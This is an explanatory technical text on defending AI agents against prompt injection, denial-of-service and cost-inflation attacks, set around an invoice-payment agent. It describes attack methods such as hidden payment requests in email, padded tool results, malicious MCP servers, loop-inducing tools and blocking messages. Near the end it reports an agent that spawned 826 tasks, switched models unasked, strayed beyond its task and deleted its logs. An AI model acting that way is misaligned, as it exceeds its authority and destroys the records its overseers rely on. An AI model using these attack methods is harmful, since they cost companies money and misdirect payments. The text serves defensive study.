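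In tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with Multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's gain over individual safeguards is small on this benchmark, but it repairs a guarantee that a determined attacker could break. However, EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that on a separate benchmark, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with Multi-CaMeL than with individual safeguards.

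### Rules on tools and arguments

A company can also restrict each tool call, whether or not the agent follows a fixed plan. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents software for writing and enforcing such restrictions. A small client program sits between the agent and its tools and sends the details of each call to a central server, which decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. The client then carries out that decision.

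A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination address and the earlier calls in the session. "Pay only accounts listed in the contract database" is a rule about arguments. "Make no payment in a session that has changed a supplier's bank details" depends on the session's history. The server can also use a language model to judge a call, but an attacker might be able to influence that model too.

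Luo and colleagues report no measurements of attacks stopped or work lost. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives results for Progent, a similar system with a language for rules about tool calls. When software generated the rules, Progent's attack success rates were 1.0% on AgentDojo and 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With rules written by people, the rate was 0%. In Muruaga's own runs on AgentDojo with hand-written rules, an agent using Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% for an undefended agent. The rules therefore lowered task completion by roughly eight or nine percentage points.

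Rules of this kind work only if the tools have meaningful names and arguments. An agent that operates a web browser may have only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where it may click would do little to define what it may do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. An order to transfer money has to appear in one of those messages, whatever the agent clicks.

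### Narrowing authority at each delegation

The company might split its invoice work between a main agent that reads the mail and a sub-agent that makes payments. If the sub-agent inherits all of the main agent's permissions, an attacker gains the same access by hijacking either one.

Muruaga proposes to reduce authority at every such step. An agent's scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$ consists of the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session. When the main agent delegates a job, the software combines the main agent's scope with the scope that the company has set for the sub-agent's role:

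$$R_{\text{sub}} = R_{\text{main}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{sub}} = X_{\text{main}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

Action types and data classes follow the same rule as resources. The sub-agent therefore gets only the permissions in both scopes and is bound by every prohibition in either. If the main agent may read mail, read contracts and make payments, and the payment role covers contracts, payments and changes to supplier records, the sub-agent may read contracts and make payments. It cannot change supplier records because the main agent lacks that permission. Limits, such as those on irreversible actions, also carry over, along with a count of how much the agents above have already used.

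Software outside the model calculates the scope and checks every call. It verifies who is calling and whether the call is within the scope and remaining limits, belongs to the current task and its declared purpose, has a person's approval if the stakes are high, and can be recorded. A call that fails any check does not run.

Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The test inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

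| Goal of the attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Alter records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-stakes calls, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those calls outright. In banking, the rate fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them.

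These checks look at the type of an action and the resource it uses, not at whether its arguments are right. A payment to a thief therefore gets through if the sub-agent has permission to make payments. On a different benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate of data-theft attacks on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also split a forbidden combination across two sessions, because the software keeps a separate history for each.

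### When an approved call changes meaning

Suppose a manager approves a payment on Friday and the bank's server carries it out on Monday. If the bank changes its software over the weekend, the same request could have a different effect.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found this problem in released software. GitHub's MCP server can create a repository, a store for code. If the call doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.4 of the server makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the description for version 1.4 can reasonably leave the setting out. If an operator then rolls the server back to version 1.3 before the call runs, the call creates a public repository when the agent intended a private one. The call has not changed, so checking its arguments would not reveal the problem.

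Kim and Kang also tested the problem with a model hosted by OpenAI. They changed a tool's default recipient while calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient.

Spelling out every argument prevented the reversal in the GitHub case, but it does not help when two versions of a tool handle the same arguments differently. One release of DBHub, a database tool, blocked a data change in read-only mode, while an older release carried it out.

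Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the software for which the model wrote it.

1. When the model produces a call, the host runtime records the exact version of the tool whose description the model saw.
2. The runtime may also record one replacement version, if an analysis of its source code shows that this particular call would have acceptable effects there.
3. When the call is due to run, the gateway sends it to the original version if that is still available. It uses the recorded replacement only after the original has been retired.
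4. If neither is available, the agent has to make a new call and obtain any necessary approval again.

Kim and Kang compared their method with simpler policies on six waiting calls, three of which would have made something public after the version change. Their method completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Insisting on the original version blocked all six, and approving the new version for every call completed all six, including the three harmful ones. The comparison is too small to show how often the problem arises in practice, but it shows why the decision has to be made for each call rather than for a whole release.

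### One invoice through the rules

Alder's invoice 118, for €4,200, arrives overnight in an email that a thief has altered. The email gives a new bank account and contains a request, in hidden text, for an additional €9,000. The company has an open purchase order with Alder for €4,200.

1. The clerk asks the agent to process the invoices that came in overnight. The planning model writes a program with one payment per invoice, to the account in the supplier's contract. The additional payment has no place in it.
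2. A model without tools reads the email and returns the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. The hidden text might still persuade it to return €9,000 as the amount of invoice 118.
3. The main agent passes these values to the payment sub-agent as data. The sub-agent may read contracts and purchase orders and request payments, but it cannot enter the thief's account in the supplier's record.
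4. The gateway checks the arguments. The account must match the contract, the amount must not exceed the purchase order, and the company must not have paid the invoice already. A request for €9,000 fails, whether it came from the hidden text or from a misreading, and a request for €4,200 passes.
5. The gateway also checks that the person who set the task may order such a payment. The clerk may, but the trainee's request would stop here.
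6. A manager approves the exact account, amount, currency and invoice number. The runtime has already recorded the version of the bank's tool.
7. Before sending the payment, the gateway confirms that the recorded version, or its permitted replacement, will carry it out.

Alder receives €4,200 in its own account. The same rules would also have allowed payment to Alder for goods that never arrived, because none of them requires delivery.

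### Turning a task into a policy

The clerk's seven-word request doesn't mention purchase orders, bank accounts or delivery, so someone or something has to supply the missing details. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent may get a different task every time.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the work is finished. Under the principle of least privilege, the only things the agent could do in GitLab are open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it may have read text from an attacker. The system could clear the agent's input and work out a new policy from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent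 loses what it learned from the earlier work.

Staff can write standing rules in advance, and they don't need many. Muruaga used three to nine forbidden pairs for each area of work. But standing rules must allow every task the agent might receive, so they would probably let it comment on any issue, not just issue 745. A model can write narrower rules from the user's request before it reads any outside text, which keeps attackers from influencing the rules. The model can still misunderstand the request, though, and Progent's attack rates were higher with automatically generated rules, which suggests that such rules leave gaps.

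Progent's later version makes it safer to change the rules during a task. A program checks mathematically whether a proposed change narrows or expands what the agent may do. It applies narrower rules automatically and asks the clerk to approve broader ones. An attacker therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without the clerk's approval, but the clerk may not know which permissions the task needs.

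In Muruaga's AgentDojo test, the software enforced the rules it was given, but 18 attacks got past it, all through gaps in those rules. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, and the other four used a combination that was not on the forbidden list. Lemkin's freeze for Replit's agent, by contrast, was the right policy, but only the model received it, in plain English, and no software enforced it by restricting the database.

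## What makes an agent system stop working when it is needed?

An accounts-payable agent that has stopped running can't leak prices or pay thieves, so it doesn't violate confidentiality or integrity, but invoices go unpaid. The agent may stop because the model provider or the bank has an outage, or because the company has used up its quota of model requests. It may also get stuck in a loop, wait in a queue behind another department's work, or receive a message from another agent that halts it.

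### How small outages add up

To pay an invoice, the agent needs the model, the mail server, the contract database and the bank's payment service. Let $a_i$ be the availability of part $i$, meaning the share of time it works. If all $n$ parts have to work and they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product

$$A = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n.$$

Suppose the model service works 99.5% of the time and each of the three tools 99.9%.

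| Part | Availability | Time down in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| Mail server | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Contract database | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Bank's payment service | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Whole agent | 99.2% | 5 hours 45 minutes |

Assuming that outages are independent makes little difference here. The agent would be down for 3 hours 36 minutes if every tool outage fell within a model outage, and for 5 hours 46 minutes if no two outages overlapped, so the product is close to the worst case.

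The table omits the paid search service because the agent can pay most invoices without it. The product includes only the parts that a task requires, such as a gateway that every request must pass through.

The 99.5% for the model is realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the Claude API, which other software uses to reach its models, was up 99.46% of the time in the 90 days to August 26 and 99.17% in the 90 days to June 10. In the spring the figure was about 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of disruption in 90 days. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls that substandard for business services. If the model were up 99.05% of the time, the accounts-payable agent would be down for about nine hours a month.

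### Losing the model by fault or by decision

Customers can't control most causes of a model outage. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers services at Microsoft, found that incidents in language-model services came mainly from infrastructure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, operations, model configuration, and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.

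A control meant to protect a customer's money can also cut off their service by mistake while the provider's servers are working. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, Anthropic announced on October 7, 2026, that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits.

In June 2026, customers lost access to two models because of a government decision. On Friday, June 12, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21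 p.m. Eastern time.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned on July 1.

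The withdrawal fell entirely within the 90 days to August 26, but Anthropic still reported 99.46% uptime for that period, presumably because the API kept serving its other models. A company that had moved its agent to Fable 5 on June 9, the day the model was released, would have had it for only about three-quarters of the time up to August 26. Buying the same model through a second cloud company would not have helped, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as soon as possible afterwards.

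A customer has little basis for estimating how often this might happen again. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework for AI models and that it remained unclear which models it covers.

### Full disks and crowded accounts

An agent can make the company's own server fail by filling the server's memory or disk. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built a testing tool, AgentDoS, to find flaws that let a user cause such failures. They chose 20 widely used open-source agents that run as web services and gave each the minimum hardware it required.

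AgentDoS searches an agent's source code for operations that store data. It then determines whether the agent frees the space after one exchange, at the end of the chat session, or never. A language model writes requests meant to trigger those operations. AgentDoS runs the requests, measures how much memory or disk they use, and has the language model revise the most promising ones until the agent stops responding or the time for that test runs out.

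The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Luo and colleagues confirmed all 36 by hand, and 15 now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Testing an agent cost about $44 in model fees on average, so developers could afford to look for such flaws themselves. The count does not measure how often attackers exploit these flaws. The small machines also made resources easier to exhaust, and the attacker in the study could send requests directly to the agent, which a supplier writing to the accounts-payable agent cannot do.

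One of the agents could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. It limited the time for each download to 30 seconds and the number of exchanges in each session, but it never deleted the files. A user who kept starting new sessions could fill the disk without exceeding either limit.

An attacker can use up almost all the disk space and leave, so that the next user's ordinary request fills the disk and fails. Luo and colleagues point out that the operator would then see an innocent user as the cause.

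Crowding also happens without an attacker. Model providers limit how many requests and tokens one account can use per minute, and several departments may share an account. If the marketing department sets an agent to summarise 10,000 customer reviews on the last working day of the month, that agent may use up the allowance and cause the clerk's requests to fail. Luo and colleagues think one customer of a large model provider is unlikely to crowd out another, because the providers isolate their customers well. The company has to isolate its own departments from one another in the same way.

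### Loops, delays and contagious blocking

An agent can get stuck repeating actions that accomplish nothing. Chuvakin (2025), in *AI agent security*, gives the example of an agent that monitors a computer system and, after a malfunction or a malicious input, keeps calling services or writing to a log until it uses up the server's resources. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can set up such a loop in advance. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes coding, operating-system and shopping agents that repeat themselves endlessly once a hidden trigger appears in their input.

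An attacker can also make an agent too slow to be useful. The attack in *OTora* made agents produce up to ten times as many reasoning tokens and slowed them by a similar factor. The agents still completed their tasks almost as accurately as before, so a test that checked only the results would miss the attack. The delay can cause harm, for example by making a payment miss the bank's daily deadline. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that hostile text can also stall a model-based safety check, which delays every agent waiting for its result.

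When agents work together, one blocked agent can block the rest. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a message that makes an agent repeat the same useless response and send the message on to its neighbours. The agent also sends the message to itself, so it stays blocked. The researchers built groups of agents with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and let them converse freely. They ran ten trials for each setting, each time giving the message to one agent chosen at random.

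The table shows the average share of agents that ended up blocked, depending on who could talk to whom.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88% | 78% | 78% | 87% |
| Cycle | 98% | 85% | 92% | 88% |
| Tree | 85% | 57% | 85% | 92% |
| Star (one agent in the centre) | 97% | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Random links | 73% | 75% | 72% | 67% |

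For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler injected instruction, which blocked between 32% and 82% of the agents. The star was the most vulnerable arrangement for every model except GPT-4o mini, and blockage in the star peaked after about four turns. Many companies would choose a star because a central coordinator is easy to manage, but the coordinator can also relay the message to every other agent.

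These models are old, and ten trials give only a rough estimate. Agents that converse freely are also easier to block than a payment sub-agent that accepts only a supplier, an invoice number and an amount. Still, the blocking messages often look harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop them.

### Limits on a single task

A timeout ends an operation that runs past a set time limit. It frees the agent from a service that has stopped responding and limits the harm from a slowdown attack. If the limit is too short, it also cuts off slow but legitimate work after the company has paid for the tokens used.

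When a payment order times out, the bank may have carried it out and only the reply may have been lost. If the runtime sends the order again, Alder could receive €4,200 twice. The runtime can prevent this by attaching the same unique number to both orders, if the bank's software recognises the number and ignores the repeat.

A step limit stops an endless loop by capping the number of calls in a task. Suppose the agent makes four tool calls per invoice and the company sets a limit of 100. On a night with ten invoices the agent finishes well below the limit, but on a night with 50 it stops halfway. The company could instead start a separate session for each invoice and allow ten calls in each. Zhang and colleagues also object to fixed limits because an attacker can spread the extra work over many turns and stay below them. This may produce a large bill without interrupting the agent.

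A depth limit caps how long a chain of delegation between agents can grow. It doesn't stop two agents from sending the same message back and forth, because those messages don't make the chain longer. To stop that loop, the runtime has to count messages across the whole task and cap the total.

Storage needs its own limits. After the AgentDoS tests found flaws in AutoGPT and other agents, AutoGPT's developers capped each download at 100 MB and each working directory at 1 GB, and made the agent delete the directory when the task ends. An agent doing a literature review might need more space than that, and developers told Luo and colleagues that they find it hard to predict which files an agent will need later.

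### Sharing capacity fairly

A per-user quota gives each person or department a fixed share of the capacity, so marketing's 10,000 reviews can't use up the finance department's requests. Fixed shares waste capacity, though. If ten departments get a tenth each, the finance department may run out on the last working day of the month while the other nine use nothing. An alternative is to guarantee each department its tenth and let it borrow whatever the others leave idle.

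The company also has to decide whose quota a request counts against. When suppliers flood the agent with email, the agent processes the messages on the clerk's behalf and uses up the clerk's quota. Limiting emails from each sender would help, unless the attacker can use many addresses.

A queue holds requests until there is capacity for them. This works well for a short burst, although requests are delayed. If requests keep arriving faster than the agent can process them, the queue and the delay keep growing, so the system eventually has to turn requests away. In a single queue, the clerk's invoices might also wait behind all 10,000 reviews. Separate queues for each department avoid that, and the finance department can put the invoices due today at the front of its own.

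### Riding out an outage

The simplest response to a failed call is to retry it. Suppose a task needs 100 model calls and each fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. If the runtime stops at the first failure, it finishes $0.995^{100}$, or 61%, of such tasks. With one retry per call, it finishes 99.75%.

During an outage, many requests fail around the same time, so an immediate retry usually fails too. Thousands of customers retrying at once also add load to a recovering service. A circuit breaker prevents this by pausing requests to the service after a set number of failures. It then sends a single trial request and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. During the pause, it blocks some requests that would have worked, and a breaker that trips too easily can turn a brief fault into a longer interruption.

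A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. If the model fails after the agent has paid 30 of 50 invoices, the runtime can use it to resume at the thirty-first. The checkpoint takes up storage and contains private data, which the company has to protect. It must also include the labels on that data, or the resumed session could treat a supplier's confidential price as public. The bank's tool may also change before a waiting payment goes out, a problem Kim and Kang studied, so the gateway has to check the payment again before sending it.

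### A second model

A fallback model takes over when the main one fails. If the two have availabilities $a$ and $b$ and fail independently, at least one of them works for a share

$$1 - (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

of the time. Two models at 99.5% would both be down for only about a minute a month. The accounts-payable agent would then be down for about 2 hours 11 minutes a month instead of 5 hours 45 minutes, almost entirely because of its tools.

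A fallback model should be unlikely to fail at the same time as the main one. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced elevated errors on all its current models at once, and IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems for 1 hour 18 minutes. Not every request failed, but if a company had chosen one Claude model as the fallback for another, both would have been affected. In the June withdrawal, however, an older Claude model would have been enough. A fallback from a different provider covers both cases, but the company then has to maintain a second contract and check that it is allowed to send its suppliers' confidential data to that provider.

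The company also needs to test the fallback's security separately, because models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attempt was 17 times as likely to succeed against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. In the CORBA tests, the same tree of agents was 57% blocked with GPT-4 and 92% blocked with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark of attacks through MCP in which models that were better at using tools were sometimes less resistant.

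An attacker may be able to choose when the switch happens. If they can exhaust the company's quota with the main provider, they can send a malicious invoice at the same time, knowing that the weaker model will read it.

Sometimes the provider switches the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. If the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. A company that uses Fable 5 for such work should test its agent with Opus 4.8 too, even if it hasn't set up its own fallback.

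Rules that software enforces outside the model, such as "pay only accounts listed in the contract database", stay the same when the model changes. Tests of a fallback model can therefore concentrate on what those rules leave to the model, such as reading the right amount from an invoice. Until the fallback passes, the company can let it read invoices and prepare payments but not send them. On the last working day of the month, the clerk would then have to check the urgent payments and send them by hand.

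## How does an agent run up costs nobody approved?

Attackers could run up other people's computing bills before language models could call tools. When a company rented a fixed number of servers, a flood of false requests might crash its website, but the rent stayed the same. Cloud providers later offered to add servers automatically as traffic rose. The website could then stay up during a flood, but its owner paid for the extra servers, perhaps until they could no longer afford to run it. Security researchers call this attack economic denial of sustainability.

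Serverless computing tied charges even more closely to requests. A customer uploads a small program, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives and charges for each run. Zhang and colleagues' *Persistent Billable State* credits Kelly, Glavin and Barrett with formalising denial of wallet for serverless computing in 2021, and applies the idea to agents.

In these older attacks, the attacker has to keep sending requests. An agent generates most of the requests itself, so a single long text from an outsider can keep adding to the bill.

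### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

Let $P$ be the number of tokens in the first input, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Suppose every tool result adds $T$ tokens and the runtime keeps them all. The first call to the model then has $P$ input tokens, the second has $P + T$, the third has $P + 2T$, and call number $N$ has $P + (N-1)T$. The total is

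$$N P + \bigl(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)\bigr)\,T = N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. The table shows the effect for $P = 2{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000$, at a price of $3 per million input tokens.

| Calls to the model | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $0.006 |
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $3.98 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 |

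Doubling the calls from 50 to 100 nearly quadruples the cost. If the runtime kept only the latest result, 50 calls would use 149,000 tokens and cost $0.45, so almost 90% of the $3.98 pays for resending old results.

The formula leaves out the model's output, which providers often charge for at a higher rate than for input. It also stops applying when the input reaches the model's length limit. The runtime then has to shorten the history or end the session.

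An attacker adds the most cost by inserting text early. An extra 10,000 tokens in the first tool result would be in 49 of the 50 inputs and cost the company $1.47, compared with $0.03 for the same text in the last result.

### What caching changes

Each input begins with a copy of the previous one, so a provider can store the processed text and charge less for the repeated part. If these cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for the 50-call session costs $0.54 instead of $3.98, because 1,274,000 of its tokens are repeats and only 51,000 are new. With 100 calls, the input costs $1.82. Caching makes both sessions much cheaper, but doubling the calls still more than triples the cost.

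The actual saving depends on the provider's prices and on whether the stored copy is still available when the next call arrives. Storing the copy can also cost money. Schmalbach, a software developer who tracks his own usage, notes that OpenAI charges for writing to the cache with GPT-5.6 Sol but did not with GPT-5.5.

### Padding a tool's results

Like the intruder at the paid search service, the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study can see the requests that reach the service and adapt the replies, but cannot change the clerk's task, the runtime's settings or the budget. The padded replies have the expected format, so a format check would accept them.

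Zhang and colleagues first tested whether padding reappears in later inputs. An agent had to find facts in a three-page document, and some of the results included 400 tokens of padding with those facts. When only the first result had padding, each of the three later calls contained about 400 extra tokens. When every result had it, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated the excess. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. The researchers discarded the token counts from two sessions because of unexplained jumps, but the remaining counts closely match the formula.

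The main experiment covered 243 sessions with models from six families. Most of the attacks combined padding with a reason to continue, such as a promise of more results on the next page. Some varied the format of the padding, sent the agent back and forth between tools, or began with short replies and lengthened them later. Another asked for long answers to increase the model's output.

The study's main measure is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. The table gives the median for harmless sessions, the median for the simplest padding attack, and the highest value across four attacks.

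| Model family | Harmless, median | Simple padding, median | Highest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 24 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55 | 3,600 | 5,750 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 40 | 2,437 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1 | 834 | 1,461 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 402 |

The harmless sessions used a different task, so they are only a rough baseline. Simple padding had little effect on Llama because all nine of those sessions ended within two turns. Across the models and attacks, the ratio correlated strongly with the average number of turns (0.79). When the researchers cut recorded attacks off after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected families shrank from about fourfold to 1.5-fold. A model can therefore score well on this measure by stopping early, which would be a drawback in an agent that has to process 50 invoices.

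The amounts were small. Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost of 69 attack sessions from a set of 256 runs. Of these, 51 cost more than $0.10, one of the study's spending limits. The median was about $0.72 and the maximum was $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. A company might not notice an extra 70 cents, but an agent that ran 10,000 such sessions a day would cost it about $7,000 more per day than it expected.

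Those prices do not include cache discounts. In a separate test with short, four-turn tasks, the researchers priced cached tokens at the lower rate, and the attacks raised costs by at most 31%. With one provider, the attack that began with short replies cost 12% less than the harmless version. The very large increases need long sessions, which is consistent with the formula.

Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often such attacks happen or explain why anyone would carry them out. Unlike a thief who redirects a payment, someone who pads search results may gain nothing except the harm to the company. A search service that charges per query has a clear motive, since it earns money from every unnecessary search. It would not need to break into anything, and its customers might struggle to tell deliberate padding from a poor search engine.

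### Keeping, dropping or compressing old results

If long sessions are expensive because the runtime resends old results, it could stop resending them, but the agent may then need something it can no longer see. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 12 tasks that took three tool calls each, such as adding up figures from several records. They ran every task separately under three policies, with one model from Groq and one from Mistral.

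- The first policy kept every result in full.
- The second kept the latest result and replaced older ones with a short marker.
- The third replaced older results with a summary of their facts, which ordinary software produced without calling a model.

In one version of the tasks, each new result repeated the facts so far, so the agent didn't need the older ones. With Groq, keeping everything cost 22.3% more than dropping old results and 21.2% more than compressing them. With Mistral, it cost 35.9% more than dropping them and 30.0% more than compressing them.

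In the other version, each fact appeared only once. Agents that dropped old results completed two of the 12 tasks with either provider. Agents that used compression completed ten with one provider and 11 with the other, and agents that kept everything completed at least ten with each. Compression therefore removed much of the cost while preserving most of the agents' ability to complete the tasks. The savings would probably be larger in longer sessions, because these tasks needed only three tool calls.

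To write the summaries, the software has to identify which facts will matter later. That is easy for the accounts-payable agent's invoices, where it could keep the supplier, invoice number and amount and drop the rest of the email. A contract is harder to compress, because a dispute in the tenth step might depend on a clause that seemed irrelevant in the second. Compression also does not stop a tool from getting the agent to make more calls or write longer answers, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with four limits on the session.

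### Three other attacks and their ratios

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, use a malicious MCP server to inflate the model's output. The server gives the correct answer only after the agent has made a series of calls, each containing long, pointless text that the model has to write. On one benchmark, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query, 658 times the 87 it wrote when the server was harmless. The smallest increase across six models and two benchmarks was about 66-fold. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 76% and 96% of queries both triggered the attack and ended with a correct answer, so a user who checked only the answers would often see nothing wrong.

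Zhou and colleagues ran the experiments in a simulator, on tasks that needed a single tool, and used a search program to refine the server's text until it worked well. The attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same hardware, so for a company that runs its own model, it would reduce availability as well as raise costs.

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 simple malicious tools to an agent's normal set. The reply from one tool suggests calling another, and although each call looks reasonable on its own, the agent eventually returns to the first tool.

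The researchers tested a coding agent on seven problems with five models. With the malicious tools, the models used between 5.5 and 142.4 times as many tokens as they did without them. MiniMax-M2's average rose from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million, and its running time rose from 82 seconds to about 38 minutes. Some sessions never finished, and the researchers had to end them. In a separate test with a general-purpose agent, a method that suppresses unnecessary reasoning text did not reliably prevent the increase, because the extra tokens came from repeated calls rather than long reasoning within a call.

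The third attack targets OpenClaw, a personal agent whose users can install "skills", packages of instructions and programs written by other people. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) built a malicious skill that makes the agent go through several stages of a fake verification process before giving it the right answer. They ran it in a full OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. Total input rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of an ordinary request. At list prices, the cost of a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 2 cents to as much as 29 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 19 cents to $1.01 at the most demanding setting, and the agent failed to return the expected result.

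The skill was supposed to make the models write out long sequences of numbers, but they often wrote small programs to produce the sequences instead, which kept their output fairly short. The cost still rose because the runtime kept resending the growing history. A defence that checks only for long outputs would miss most of this spending.

The four headline figures measure different things.

| Source | What the attacker controls | What the ratio counts | Baseline | Highest ratio |
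|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from a connected service | Input tokens | First call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | An MCP server | Output tokens | Same queries with a harmless server | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 added tools | Input and output tokens | Same problems without those tools | 142.4 |
| Dong and Lu | An installed skill | Input tokens | An ordinary request | 16.4 |

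The baseline in the first row produces a high ratio even without an attack. The 50-call session in the worked example involves no attack, but its total input is 662 times that of its first call. Zhou and colleagues' measure would give the same session a ratio of 1, because nothing has increased its output.

A ratio also depends on how much the agent normally uses. In Lee and colleagues' test, GLM-4.6 had a ratio of 101, lower than MiniMax-M2's, but used 33.8 million tokens, about five times as many, because its normal usage was already high. OpenClaw's normal usage is also high. An ordinary request took between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, partly because the runtime includes the instructions for every enabled skill.

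The cost of a session is more useful for setting a budget than any of these ratios. At $3 per million tokens and without cache discounts, the GLM-4.6 sessions would cost about $101 each. The 57,255 output tokens behind the 658-fold increase would cost about 86 cents at a typical output price of $15 per million, plus the cost of the input.

### Runaway spending without an attacker

Agents have run up much larger bills by accident. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. A financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which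 cost about $50,000.

The agent was making more than four calls a second, too fast for anyone to approve them individually, and a weekly cost report would have arrived far too late. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions. Each further attempt cost money and could not repair the value. Churchill argues that the agent should have stopped and asked a person for help when the tool failed.

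An agent that repeatedly retries failed tool calls runs up costs even when a single call is cheap. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that failed calls can make token use grow out of control, because the runtime resends the full history with each attempt. Error messages add to that history, so they increase token use just as an attacker's padding does.

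In another accident, one agent started many others. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex user who asked an agent in July to check a product's user interface. The agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and also worked on servers, login systems and release preparations. The user had set no spending limits. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per child task, so a $100 limit on each task might have stopped few of them, and the user needed a limit on total spending.

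The estimate is uncertain because the agent deleted most of its logs. Local counters for just 104 of the child tasks showed about 147.9 billion tokens, which would cost $443,700 at $3 per million. Either most of those tokens were much cheaper, as cached tokens can be, or the counters overstated the usage. The agent was running on an early test version of Codex, so the case is weak evidence of how often the released product behaves this way.

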